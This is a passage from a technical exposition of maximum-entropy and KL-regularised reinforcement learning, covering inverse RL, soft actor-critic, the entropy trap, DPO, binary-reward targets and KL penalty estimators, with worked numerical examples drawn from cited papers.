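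The delay can grow exponentially with the length of the task. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) describes a chain of states with an unknown reward of 1 or −1 at the far end. An agent that follows the exponential rule leaves the chain with probability one half at every state, so each extra state doubles the expected number of attempts needed to reach the end. The paper defines optimality as the event that the unknown best policy would reach a state and take a given action there. A policy based on the probability of that event needs about two attempts, however long the chain is.

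These results weaken the claim that control as inference is a principled way to explore. They do not affect its use when the rewards are known, and both papers acknowledge that such algorithms perform well when exploration is not the main difficulty.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The same model can also be used to infer reward from behaviour. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher records people's choices, assumes the choices follow a Boltzmann distribution, and looks for the reward that makes them likely.

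Suppose the data are drivers' routes, and the reward is a weighted sum of features such as minutes on motorways and number of turns. The researcher finds the distribution with the greatest entropy whose average features match those of the recorded routes. This is Jaynes's problem with features in place of energy, and each weight in the reward is a Lagrange multiplier. Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that fitting the weights by maximum likelihood gives the same answer. If drivers average 12 minutes on motorways and the model's routes average only 8, the next update raises the weight on motorway minutes.

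Chance is a problem here too, because the entropy of a whole history includes the randomness of the world, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. At T = 1, the agent would be eight times as likely to choose an action that leads to one of eight equally likely states as an equally rewarding action with a certain result. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) explains that Ziebart and colleagues designed the original 2008 method for deterministic worlds and introduced causal entropy in 2010 for random ones. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows at the time.

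Behaviour never determines the reward completely. Choices depend only on r/T, so someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly looks the same as someone who cares little and chooses carefully. Gleave and Toyer add that different rewards can fit all the recorded behaviour equally well and still lead to different actions in unrecorded situations.

Developers use the two-option version of this model to train language models on human feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the standard formula, in which the probability that a person prefers answer x to answer y is

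1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(x) − r(y)))).

Here β measures how consistently people choose the better answer. If β = 1, then exp(r(x) − r(y)) is the odds that a person prefers x to y, which gives the reward a definite meaning as evidence. But penalised training at temperature T multiplies the model's odds of producing x rather than y by those preference odds raised to the power 1/T. If two thirds of people prefer x, the preference odds are 2 to 1, and training at T = 0.1 multiplies the model's odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, as if ten independent comparisons had all favoured x.

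### When people err systematically

The main objection to this model is that it treats every mistake as noise, as if people erred at random and less often when more is at stake. But many human errors are systematic. Horter and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 80% of annotators make this mistake, the formula with β = 1 gives the wrong answer a reward 1.39 higher than the right one, and recruiting more annotators makes that estimate more precise without correcting it.

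*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises two results that strengthen the objection. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that researchers generally cannot infer both what people want and how they make mistakes from behaviour alone, so they need outside information about one of them. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward. They also found that, given enough data, the Boltzmann assumption still identifies the best actions if people choose them more often than any others. The Linda example violates that condition. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that a person who fit the Boltzmann model perfectly would have to know the exact value of every action, which is a strange requirement for a model of limited rationality.

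In the model's defence, Gleave and Toyer point out two practical advantages. It gives every recorded choice some probability, so a single mistake does not rule out the true reward, and the approach has scaled to simulated robots. The first advantage helps with occasional mistakes but not with shared biases.

Researchers can also learn how people err. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour, including suboptimal behaviour. This requires examples with known rewards, the kind of outside information that Armstrong and Mindermann showed is needed.

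Horter and colleagues instead let β vary between comparisons. A language model estimates the probability that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and a high estimate lowers β for that comparison. Suppose three people choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the biased answer's reward is 1.10 higher. With β = 0.1 for the three and 0.9 for the other, the correct answer's reward is 1.7 higher. In experiments with the same three-to-one ratio, models trained with this method chose unbiased answers more often than models trained without it.

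A low β can only weaken a comparison, though. If everyone chooses the biased answer, any positive β still gives that answer the higher reward. The method also depends on the judge detecting the bias, and the researchers had to correct its judgements using 20 labelled examples of each type. They simulated the biased annotators by relabelling questions with known answers, so it is unclear how well the method would handle real annotators' mistakes.

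## Reward and entropy over many steps

Each decision a robot makes changes the situation in which it makes the next, so the value of an action includes the rewards it leads to later. With an entropy bonus, the value also includes the entropy of the robot's later choices, which can be higher in situations that leave more room for varied behaviour.

Write s for the state, a for the action and r(s, a) for the reward. A discount factor d, slightly below 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count d^t times as much as an immediate one. (Most papers call it γ, but that letter stood for a target cost above.) The agent maximises the expected value of

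Σ d^t [r(s_t, a_t) + T·S(π(·|s_t))],

where S(π(·|s)) is the entropy of the policy π in state s. This sum counts only the randomness of the agent's own actions, as in Levine's repaired version of control as inference.

### The soft Bellman equations

Let V(s) be the largest value of this sum when the agent starts in state s. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a first and behaving optimally afterwards. Then

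Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + d·E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Once Q is known, the choice in state s is a single decision with Q(s, a) as its reward. The lowest value of L is −log Z, so the highest value of expected reward plus T times entropy is T log Z. Therefore

V(s) = T log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T), and π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/T).

These are the soft Bellman equations. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses them as the starting point for general tasks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). The soft value is at least that maximum and exceeds it by at most T log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions.

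V and Q depend on each other, but repeated substitution solves for both. If every Q-value is within ε of its true value, so is every V, because a log-sum-exp changes by no more than the largest change in any of its inputs. The next round of Q-values multiplies V by the discount factor d, so their error is at most dε. At d = 0.99, a hundred rounds reduce the error bound by about 63%. The same argument shows that there is only one solution.

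The entropy available later affects which action the agent takes now. Suppose it can enter a corridor with one exit, which gives a reward of 1, or a room with ten exits, which give no reward. With no discounting and T = 1, the corridor has soft value 1 and the room has soft value log 10 ≈ 2.30, so the agent enters the room 79% of the time. Its policy gives the Boltzmann distribution over the eleven complete paths. The ten worse options again outweigh the better one, but here they affect a choice between two actions one step earlier. The agent favours the corridor only if T is below 1/log 10 ≈ 0.43.

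Adding a constant to the entropy of a single choice doesn't change which policy is best, but adding a positive constant at every step of a long task rewards longer episodes. Suppose a robot's episode ends when it falls. If its software measures a motor command from −1,000 to 1,000 instead of from −1 to 1, the entropy rises by log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 per step, and the robot receives an extra 6.9T for every step it stays upright. With the range from −1 to 1, the entropy can be negative, in which case the entropy term lowers the robot's total reward with each further step.

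### Soft actor-critic

For a robot with continuous states and actions, nobody can solve the equations exactly. Soft actor-critic (Haarnoja et al., 2018) approximates the solution with neural networks. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse et al., 2026) describes its now common form. The agent acts, stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a large memory called a replay buffer, and repeatedly draws batches from it for three updates.

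The critic is a network that estimates Q. For each stored transition, the algorithm draws an action a′ from the current policy in state s′ and calculates the target

y = r + d [Q(s′, a′) − T log π(a′|s′)].

It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target y. If r = 1, d = 0.99, T = 0.2, Q(s′, a′) = 10 and the policy has density 0.5 at a′, the target is 11.04, including 0.14 from entropy. The Q-value in the target comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic, because otherwise each update would also shift its own target. Old transitions remain usable because the current policy affects the target only through a′.

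The actor is a network that outputs the policy, usually as the mean and width of a Gaussian distribution for each part of the action. The algorithm trains the actor to lower the average of T log π(a|s) − Q(s, a). This average is T times the reverse KL divergence from the Boltzmann distribution exp(Q/T)/Z, up to a term in Z that doesn't affect the gradient. Each sampled action is the mean plus the width times random noise, squashed into the allowed range, so the algorithm can use the critic's slope with respect to the action to adjust the actor.

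The last update sets the temperature T. The designer chooses a target entropy S₀, and the algorithm lowers T when the policy's entropy is above S₀ and raises it when the entropy is below. T is the multiplier of an entropy constraint, just as β was the multiplier of a constraint on cost. This removes the dependence on reward scale, because doubling every reward doubles T and leaves the ideal policy unchanged. By default, S₀ is minus the number of action dimensions, as Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind Your Entropy*. For one dimension with a range from −1 to 1, an entropy of −1 corresponds to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.09. This default is a convention, and the theory does not imply that a task needs this much randomness.

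Kleuker and colleagues tested how much the details of the critic matter in about 27,000 training runs on fourteen tasks, drawing the settings at random instead of tuning them for each method. Training the critic on differences between Q-values did not improve results, though they had expected it might, since the policy depends only on those differences. On continuous control, it helped to use a target that adds up the rewards and entropy bonuses of several stored steps before relying on the critic's estimate. This target is biased in principle, because an older policy chose the stored actions, but it worked without correction. When one configuration had to serve all the continuous tasks, the version with this target lost 14% of its best score, compared with 18% for standard soft actor-critic and 38% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far each update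 can move the policy. On tasks with discrete actions, none of the six variants clearly beat the standard version.

### Gaussian and diffusion policies

A Gaussian has one peak. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the Boltzmann distribution has a peak on each side, and a Gaussian with a small reverse divergence must concentrate on one of them. Minimizing the forward divergence gives a worse result here, because the Gaussian then matches the target's mean, which steers the robot toward the obstacle.

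Even with a single peak, the fit can be slow. *Bidirectional Soft Actor-Critic* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) fitted one Gaussian to another by gradient descent on the reverse divergence, and after 8,000 rounds the mean and width were still wrong. The forward solution needs no descent, because it copies the target's mean and variance in each action dimension, but it does not guarantee that the new policy has a higher expected Q-value. The paper's method therefore starts each policy update from the forward solution and refines it with the reverse divergence, which raised rewards by up to 30% on simulated control tasks. To compute the means and variances efficiently, the method needs a critic that sums the outputs of separate networks, one for each action dimension.

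Diffusion policies can represent action distributions with several peaks. Such a policy starts from a fixed point or from noise, takes many small random steps guided by a network, and uses the end point as the action. Soft actor-critic cannot use a diffusion policy directly, because its critic and actor both need log π(a|s), and calculating that would require summing over every path that ends at a.

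*Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (Thilges, Celik et al., 2026) surveys ways to avoid this problem. Some methods differentiate through the whole chain of steps, which takes a lot of memory. Others weight sampled actions by their Q-values, which scales badly to high-dimensional actions. A third group follows the slope of Q, but often without guaranteeing that the actions will have the Boltzmann distribution.

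Their own method also uses the slope of Q, but with this guarantee if the networks can represent the exact solution. It generates an action, calculates the slope of Q/T there, and samples random points between the start and the action from a known formula. The steering network then learns to push those points in the direction of the slope. For the critic, the method replaces the entropy with a lower bound. Without steering, the process produces every allowed action equally often, and the bound is the entropy of that uniform distribution minus a measure of how strongly the network steers. The bound equals the policy's entropy once the policy has reached its Boltzmann target.

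On a simulated humanoid robot, one round of network updates took 1.11 seconds with 16 diffusion steps and 1.12 with 128, compared with 1.01 for a fast Gaussian method. Differentiating through the chain took 11 seconds with 16 steps and 82 with 128. Performance was more mixed across 63 environments. The diffusion policy won by a large margin on the hardest suite, which includes whole-body manipulation, but was about level with the Gaussian method on tabletop manipulation and slightly behind it on humanoid walking. It beat the Gaussian method on walking only when the robot sampled 16 actions and executed the one with the highest Q-value, and actions chosen this way no longer follow the Boltzmann distribution. Thilges and colleagues also found little improvement from larger actors. Many of these tasks may have just one good way to act in most states.

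### Faster convergence, to a slightly different answer

Entropy can speed up learning even when the agent has nothing to explore. Mei and colleagues study policies stored as a table of numbers, with probabilities proportional to their exponentials, and assume that the learner knows the exact gradient. For a single choice, the gradient for action a is

π(a)(r(a) − E[r]).

A good action that is currently rare therefore gains probability very slowly. In one example, three actions have rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the learner is close to the best policy after 100 steps. Starting from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it first drifts towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

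Without entropy, the error falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so reducing it a hundredfold takes about a hundred times as many steps. Mei and colleagues prove that this method cannot do better. Adding an entropy bonus keeps every action's probability above some positive level, which makes the error shrink by at least a fixed percentage at every step (linear convergence).

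That level can be very low, though. For a single choice, the guaranteed reduction per step is proportional to the probability of the least likely action. In the three-action example, with the largest step size the theorem allows, this reduction is about 18% near the solution at T = 1 and less than 0.01% at T = 0.1.

*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) avoids this weakness with a different update. The natural policy gradient corrects for the very unequal effects that equal changes to the table can have on the probabilities. Each update raises the old policy to a power below 1 and multiplies it by an exponential of the soft Q-values. With the largest step size, the power is zero and the new policy is proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q belongs to the old policy. The error is then multiplied by d each round,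 whatever the temperature. At d = 0.99, making it a thousand times smaller takes about 690 rounds. If the Q-values are slightly wrong, the error shrinks at the same rate until it reaches a floor proportional to the error in the Q-values. Bhandari and Russo also proved linear convergence without entropy, for a learner that searches for the best step size in every round.

All of these rates describe progress towards the optimum of the regularised problem. For a single choice, that optimum loses at most T log|A| of true reward, by the earlier bound on the loss from randomising. Over many discounted steps, the same argument gives a bound of T log|A|/(1 − d). With ten actions, d = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted total can reach 100. The bound is then 2.3 at T = 0.01, which is small, but 230 at T = 1, which exceeds the maximum total and so guarantees nothing. Mei and colleagues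 suggest switching the bonus off after a first phase or lowering T gradually, but leave the general theory of a falling temperature open.

The bound needs another form when actions are continuous, because a deterministic policy then has an entropy of minus infinity instead of zero. If in every state some best policy can choose freely within a fraction f of the action range, log(1/f) replaces log|A|. The guarantee is therefore weakest in tasks that require precise actions, where f is small.

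### The entropy trap

The entropy bonus can also do the most damage in tasks that require precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this first in a toy problem where every action is a number between −1 and 1. In the first state, a negative number leads to a good state and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The best plan is to go to the good state and pick a number near zero.

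At T = 1, the soft value of the good state is log(0.2e + 1.8e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.61, and that of the bad state is log(2e⁻¹) ≈ −0.31. After discounting, these become −0.603 and −0.304, so the agent prefers the bad state. The good state offers 2 more reward, but the bad one lets the agent randomize over a range of actions ten times as wide, which is worth T log 10 ≈ 2.30, as in the example of the corridor and the room. Below T = 2/log 10 ≈ 0.87, the agent prefers the good state.

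| Temperature T | Soft Q-value of heading for the good state | Soft Q-value of heading for the bad state | Exact policy chooses the good state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.20 | 0.38 | 22% |
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.30 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.65 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.85 | 99.95% |

The exact policy at T = 1 still chooses the good state 43% of the time, but almost all soft actor-critic runs ended in the bad state. This is partly because soft actor-critic used a Gaussian policy. In the good state, the Gaussian's standard deviation had to shrink to 0.027 to keep its tails away from the penalty of −20. This lowered its entropy so much that the discounted soft value fell to about −1.70, compared with −0.49 for the bad state. In the first state, a Gaussian also cannot easily split its probability between the two halves of the range. PPO, which ran without an entropy bonus, learned the right policy.

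The theorem in the paper generalises the toy problem to any task with continuous actions. For any state s, the builder of the task can insert a new state between s and each state that can follow it. In the new state, some actions lead on as before and the rest lead to a dead end. The soft value of the inserted state depends on how much of the action range each group covers and on the reward at the dead end, so the builder can give it any value. Because the policy in s is proportional to exp(Q/T), the builder can make any policy in s optimal for reward plus entropy without changing the policies in the other original states. Suitable rewards in the inserted states also leave the policy that is best for reward alone unchanged. By doing this everywhere, the builder can make the agent that maximises reward plus entropy behave like the worst possible policy in the original task. More training does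 not help, because training converges to this behaviour.

This trap is a worst case, and whoever builds it has to know T. Zhang, Chang and Gao show that rewards can be chosen to create a trap at any temperature. But in the toy problem, the bad state can attract the agent only if its reward is less than T log 10 below that of the good state, which is a difference of 0.46 at T = 0.2. The agent can lose more only if the imbalance in room for random actions is larger or recurs over more steps. Both can happen with real robots. If eight joints each have to stay within a tenth of their range, the imbalance at a single step can offset a reward difference of up to 8 log 10 ≈ 18.4 times T.

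The control experiments test whether this happens in practice. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and walking with a four-legged robot. It had no trouble with the quadrotor when the simulation was simplified. The two methods differ in much more than entropy, so this comparison is weak evidence about the cause. Zhang, Chang and Gao also trained a second critic on the same data without the entropy terms, which gives a more informative comparison. When the vehicle was about to leave the track, the plain critic gave its highest values to a small region of actions that braked and steered back, close to what PPO did. The soft critic gave high values to a broad region of actions that took the vehicle further off course.

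SAC-AdaEnt, a modified version of SAC, uses the plain critic wherever the two critics disagree strongly. The trap comes from rewarding future entropy, and this switch removes that reward. The actor still gets its bonus for randomness in the current state.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, T = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, T tuned automatically | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
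| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

Higher scores are better, and the ranges are standard deviations. On the quadrotor, the change roughly halved the penalty and made the results much more consistent. Scores on the vehicle also improved, but their ranges overlap widely. Automatic tuning helped on the vehicle and hurt on the quadrotor, which is understandable because it adjusts one temperature for all states, while some states require more precision than others. The same change also improved soft Q-learning, an older method with the same objective, on both tasks. SAC-AdaEnt is more a diagnostic than a practical algorithm because comparing the critics requires sampling actions across the whole range, which is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

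### The case for the bonus

In the same set of experiments, soft actor-critic clearly beat PPO on three other tasks. In one, an agent has to reach a goal behind a wall. Moving straight ahead brings it closer and earns an immediate reward, so PPO settled in front of the wall and tried fewer alternatives as its policy narrowed. Soft actor-critic kept its actions varied enough to find the way around. On the one-legged Hopper, it leaned forward, a risky move that its plain critic rated poorly at that stage of training but that led to better hopping later. In both cases, the soft values were inaccurate as estimates of the current reward but still useful.

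Cen and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Ahmed and colleagues, whose visualisations suggest that entropy smooths the objective and so allows larger learning steps.

The remaining argument concerns robustness. Eysenbach and Levine proved in 2021 that maximising reward plus entropy solves some robust control problems, in which the agent has to do well even if its environment changes for the worse. A single choice shows how this can work. Suppose an adversary sees the agent's policy π, picks any distribution q and changes each reward from r(a) to

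r(a) − T log(|A| q(a)).

An even q changes nothing, and the adversary can make some actions worse only by making others better. The agent's expected reward becomes

E_π[r] + T·S(π) + T·KL(π‖q) − T log|A|.

The adversary does the most harm by choosing q = π, which makes the divergence zero. This leaves reward plus T times entropy, minus a constant, so the Boltzmann distribution is the policy with the best worst case. For the ten options at T = 1, the worst case is −2.30 for always picking the good one, −1.80 for picking uniformly at random and −1.51 for the Boltzmann distribution.

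This argument also explains the trap. In the toy problem at T = 1, such an adversary could push the expected reward in the good state down to −1.30, even against the best policy there, but could not push the reward in the bad state below −1. Avoiding the good state makes sense only if the narrow window of good actions might move. The temperature sets how large a change the agent guards against, which a designer who chose T only to encourage exploration probably hasn't considered.

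### A budget for the whole trajectory

Since some states need more precision than others, a designer might want to limit entropy over a whole run instead of at each step. Zhan and colleagues propose this in *Mind Your Entropy*. They object that standard tuning considers only the entropy of the current step and requires the same amount in every state. The second objection is slightly too strong, because all states share one temperature, so tuning can hold only their average entropy near the target. They also point out that the critic's targets shift whenever T changes, even if the policy and the rewards stay the same.

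The method trains one critic on reward alone and another on future entropy alone. Neither critic's training target contains the temperature T, so changing T doesn't disturb them. The actor maximises the reward critic's value plus T times the total of current and future entropy, which is the usual soft objective. The algorithm then adjusts T until that total matches a budget of ρS₀/(1 − d) for the whole trajectory, where S₀ is the standard target for one step. Because S₀ is negative, a larger ρ makes the policy less random.

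Zhan and colleagues added this to DSAC-T, a strong descendant of soft actor-critic, and ran the combined method five times on each of eight simulated control tasks. It scored highest on seven and tied on the other. On the 17-dimensional Humanoid, it scored 12,542, against 10,829 for DSAC-T and 9,336 for soft actor-critic. It beat the next-best method by about 21% on the two-legged Walker2d and 22% on the four-legged Ant, but by only 7% on Hopper.

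On Humanoid, they also removed the components one at a time:

| Version | Score on Humanoid |
|---|---|
| Full method, ρ = 20 | 12,542 ± 280 |
| Separate critics, but standard step-by-step tuning, ρ = 20 | 11,786 ± 374 |
| DSAC-T with ρ = 20 | 11,455 ± 404 |
| DSAC-T with its usual target, ρ = 1 | 10,829 ± 243 |

The trajectory budget accounts for 756 of the 1,713 points gained, and the separate critics for 331. The other 626 came from lowering the entropy target, which any user of DSAC-T could do. With ρ = 20, the budget sets a target average entropy of −20 per action dimension, the entropy of a uniform distribution about two billionths of a unit wide. (Actions pushed up against their limits can also have very low entropy.) The best setting on this task therefore targeted almost no randomness. Zhan and colleagues chose ρ = 20 for Humanoid and Walker2d because those robots easily fall over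 when their actions are too random, and kept ρ = 1 on the other six tasks. At ρ = 30 the score fell to 11,747.

The theory behind the method is weaker than the results. It gives an upper bound on the return, equal to the return of the standard soft optimum plus T times the difference between that optimum's entropy and the budget. Lowering the budget raises this bound but does not necessarily bring the agent closer to it. The method also leaves the entropy trap in place at any given temperature, because the actor still receives a reward of T for each unit of future entropy. It helps with the trap only indirectly, because a tight budget lowers T, and the agent prefers the good state when T is low enough.

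## Language models trained with a penalty for leaving a reference model

An entropy bonus works badly for language models because it pulls them towards uniformly random text, which is gibberish. Suppose fluent writing leaves about 20 sensible choices for each token, out of a vocabulary of 50,000. Then there are about e⁷⁸² times as many possible texts of 100 tokens as sensible ones. With an entropy bonus, the sensible texts are more likely in total than the rest only if their reward is higher by more than about 782T. At T = 0.1 that is a difference of about 78, which is impossible if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

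A trained language model already gives gibberish almost no probability, so developers penalise divergence from such a model instead. The reference π0 is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. For each prompt x, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − T·KL(π(·|x)‖π0(·|x)),

where y is a response drawn from the policy π. The optimum is the tilted distribution

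π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/T) / Z(x),

with a separate Z for each prompt. Korbak and colleagues' reading of this distribution as a posterior changes nothing in the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from 2026, gives the usual motive for the penalty, which is that a model trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors.

The reward usually arrives only at the end of a response, but the penalty can be spread over the tokens, because the divergence between two distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which subtracts T log(π/π0) at every token and adds the reward at the last one. The soft Bellman equations then hold with each token weighted by its probability under π0. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses this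 to write the Q-value of a token as T log(π/π0) + V, so that fitting Q-values also trains the policy. On summarisation and dialogue with a one-billion-parameter model, this method did as well as PPO on the penalised objective, and a language model judge preferred its answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

Training on human feedback traditionally has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then use reinforcement learning to maximise that reward minus the penalty. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) how to merge the stages, by solving the formula for the optimum for the reward:

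r(x, y) = T log(π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + T log Z(x).

Nobody can calculate Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response. But in the standard model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers y to y′ depends only on r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Both responses answer the same prompt, so T log Z(x) cancels, and the probability becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−T [log(π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)) − log(π*(y′|x)/π0(y′|x))])).

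Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes the model being trained for π* and adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices likely. It needs no reward model and no sampling during training. In the ideal case, it reaches the same tilted distribution as penalised reinforcement learning would with the true reward.

The fit has no finite solution if everyone prefers y. The loss then keeps falling as the model moves further from the reference, whatever the value of T. This happens easily because many datasets contain only one judgement of each pair.

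The method spread quickly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train than the two-stage method. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, note its use in open-source chatbots and in Meta's Llama models. Researchers are still extending it. For example, *FestDPO* (2026) adapts it to generators that produce a sample in a few steps.

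Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the derivation equating DPO with penalised reinforcement learning assumes a model that can represent any distribution over responses. The equivalence can fail when the model is more limited. Their counterexample has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a uniform reference model. The trained model has a single adjustable number θ, which gives the responses weights e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

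Suppose T = 1 and people compare only the first response with the third. They prefer the first in 73% of comparisons, and DPO matches that figure by setting θ = 1. The probability of the best response, which does not appear in the data, drops from 33% to 9%.

| Training at T = 1 | Probability of the best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, comparing only the first and third responses | 9% | 1.85 |
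| DPO, comparing all three pairs equally often | 48% | 2.17 |
| Maximising the penalised objective directly | 66% | 2.42 |

More data of the same kind would not help, since the fit to the recorded comparisons is already perfect. Penalised reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it weights responses by how often the model produces them, whereas DPO weights them by how often they appear in the data. Gopalan and colleagues add extra variables to the DPO loss to steer it towards the reinforcement-learning solution, and in their tests the modified version agreed better with held-out human preferences. They also cite earlier findings that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response if it lowers the probability of the rejected one further.

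*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) connects the difference to the direction of the divergence: a generalised DPO loss minimises the forward divergence from the tilted distribution, whereas reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence. The two methods agree when the model can represent the tilted distribution and differ otherwise, as they did for the independent agents in the matching game.

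### When answers are right or wrong

Much recent training uses tasks such as mathematics, where a program checks the answer and the reward is 1 or 0. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the target for this case. If the reference is right with probability A, then Z = 1 − A + A·exp(1/T), and the target's success rate is

μ = A·exp(1/T) / (1 − A + A·exp(1/T)).

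In other words, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of exp(1/T). A developer who wants a particular success rate can solve for the temperature:

1/T = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A).

The target keeps the reference's proportions among the right answers, and likewise among the wrong ones. Its divergence from the reference is therefore the same as if there were only two outcomes:

KL = μ log(μ/A) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − A)).

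This cost rises with μ towards a ceiling of −log A.

| Reference's success rate A | Success at T = 1 | Success at T = 0.2 | T for 90% success | KL at 90% success | Ceiling −log A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% | 60% | 0.15 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 94% | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 99% | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The same temperature corresponds to very different target success rates for different reference models. Dymetman therefore recommends specifying μ, estimating A from a batch of the reference model's answers, and then calculating T.

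That works for a single prompt, but a real training set mixes easy and hard ones. Suppose the reference succeeds 1% of the time on half the prompts and 50% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 25.5%, for which the formula gives T = 0.31 to reach a 90% target. At that temperature, the ideal model succeeds 21% of the time on the hard prompts and 96% on the easy ones, an average of only 59%. To reach 90%, a developer would have to choose T so that the average of μ over the prompts is 90%, or give each prompt its own T.

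As T falls to zero, the target becomes the reference model conditioned on the answer being right. Wrong answers get zero probability, and right answers keep their relative probabilities. In one of Dymetman's examples, the reference model gives three right answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the limit gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

As with any tied outcomes, the incentive to keep all three answers is weak at low temperatures. A model that always gives the first answer has a divergence of 2.30 from the reference, compared with 0.69 for the limiting distribution, so it loses only 1.61T. At T = 0.001, that is less than two thousandths of the reward for one right answer. The limiting distribution also cannot serve as a target for the reverse divergence, which is infinite for any model that gives a wrong answer any probability, although the forward divergence from it is finite.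 When a model cannot represent the target, a low T favours whichever available distribution is right most often, even if it produces very few different answers.

### Estimating the penalty

No one can compute the divergence exactly for whole responses, because it is a sum over all of them. Training programs estimate it from the responses the model has just written. Let ρ = π0/π be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists the common estimators:

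- K1 = −log ρ
- K2 = (log ρ)²/2
- K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

OpenAI's InstructGPT used K1, while DeepSeek's original version of GRPO used K3. Both average to the divergence, since ρ − 1 averages zero over the model's own samples. K1 can be negative for a single token, but K3, like the divergence itself, cannot. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that K3 has lower variance, which helps keep training stable.

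An accurate estimate of the penalty does not guarantee an accurate gradient. Changing the model's weights alters an estimator's average in two ways, by changing the estimate for each sample and by changing how often each sample occurs. Putting the estimator in the loss and differentiating it captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward captures only the second.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, A and B. The reference gives them equal probability, and the trained model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The true divergence is 0.193, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds of A is 0.222. Training descends this gradient, so a positive value moves the model back towards the reference.

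| Estimator | Value if A comes up | Value if B comes up | Average value | Average gradient, in the loss | Average gradient, in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| K2 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| K3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

K1 in the loss adds noise without pulling the model towards the reference. K2 in the loss gives the right gradient, even though its average value is wrong. In this example, K3 in the reward pushes the model further from the reference, because it penalises the rare token B more than the common token A.

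K3 in the loss is GRPO's choice. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, prove that, for a single choice, its gradient belongs to the divergence with the arguments swapped, KL(π0‖π). The ideal solution is then no longer the tilted distribution but

π(y) = T·π0(y) / (λ − r(y)),

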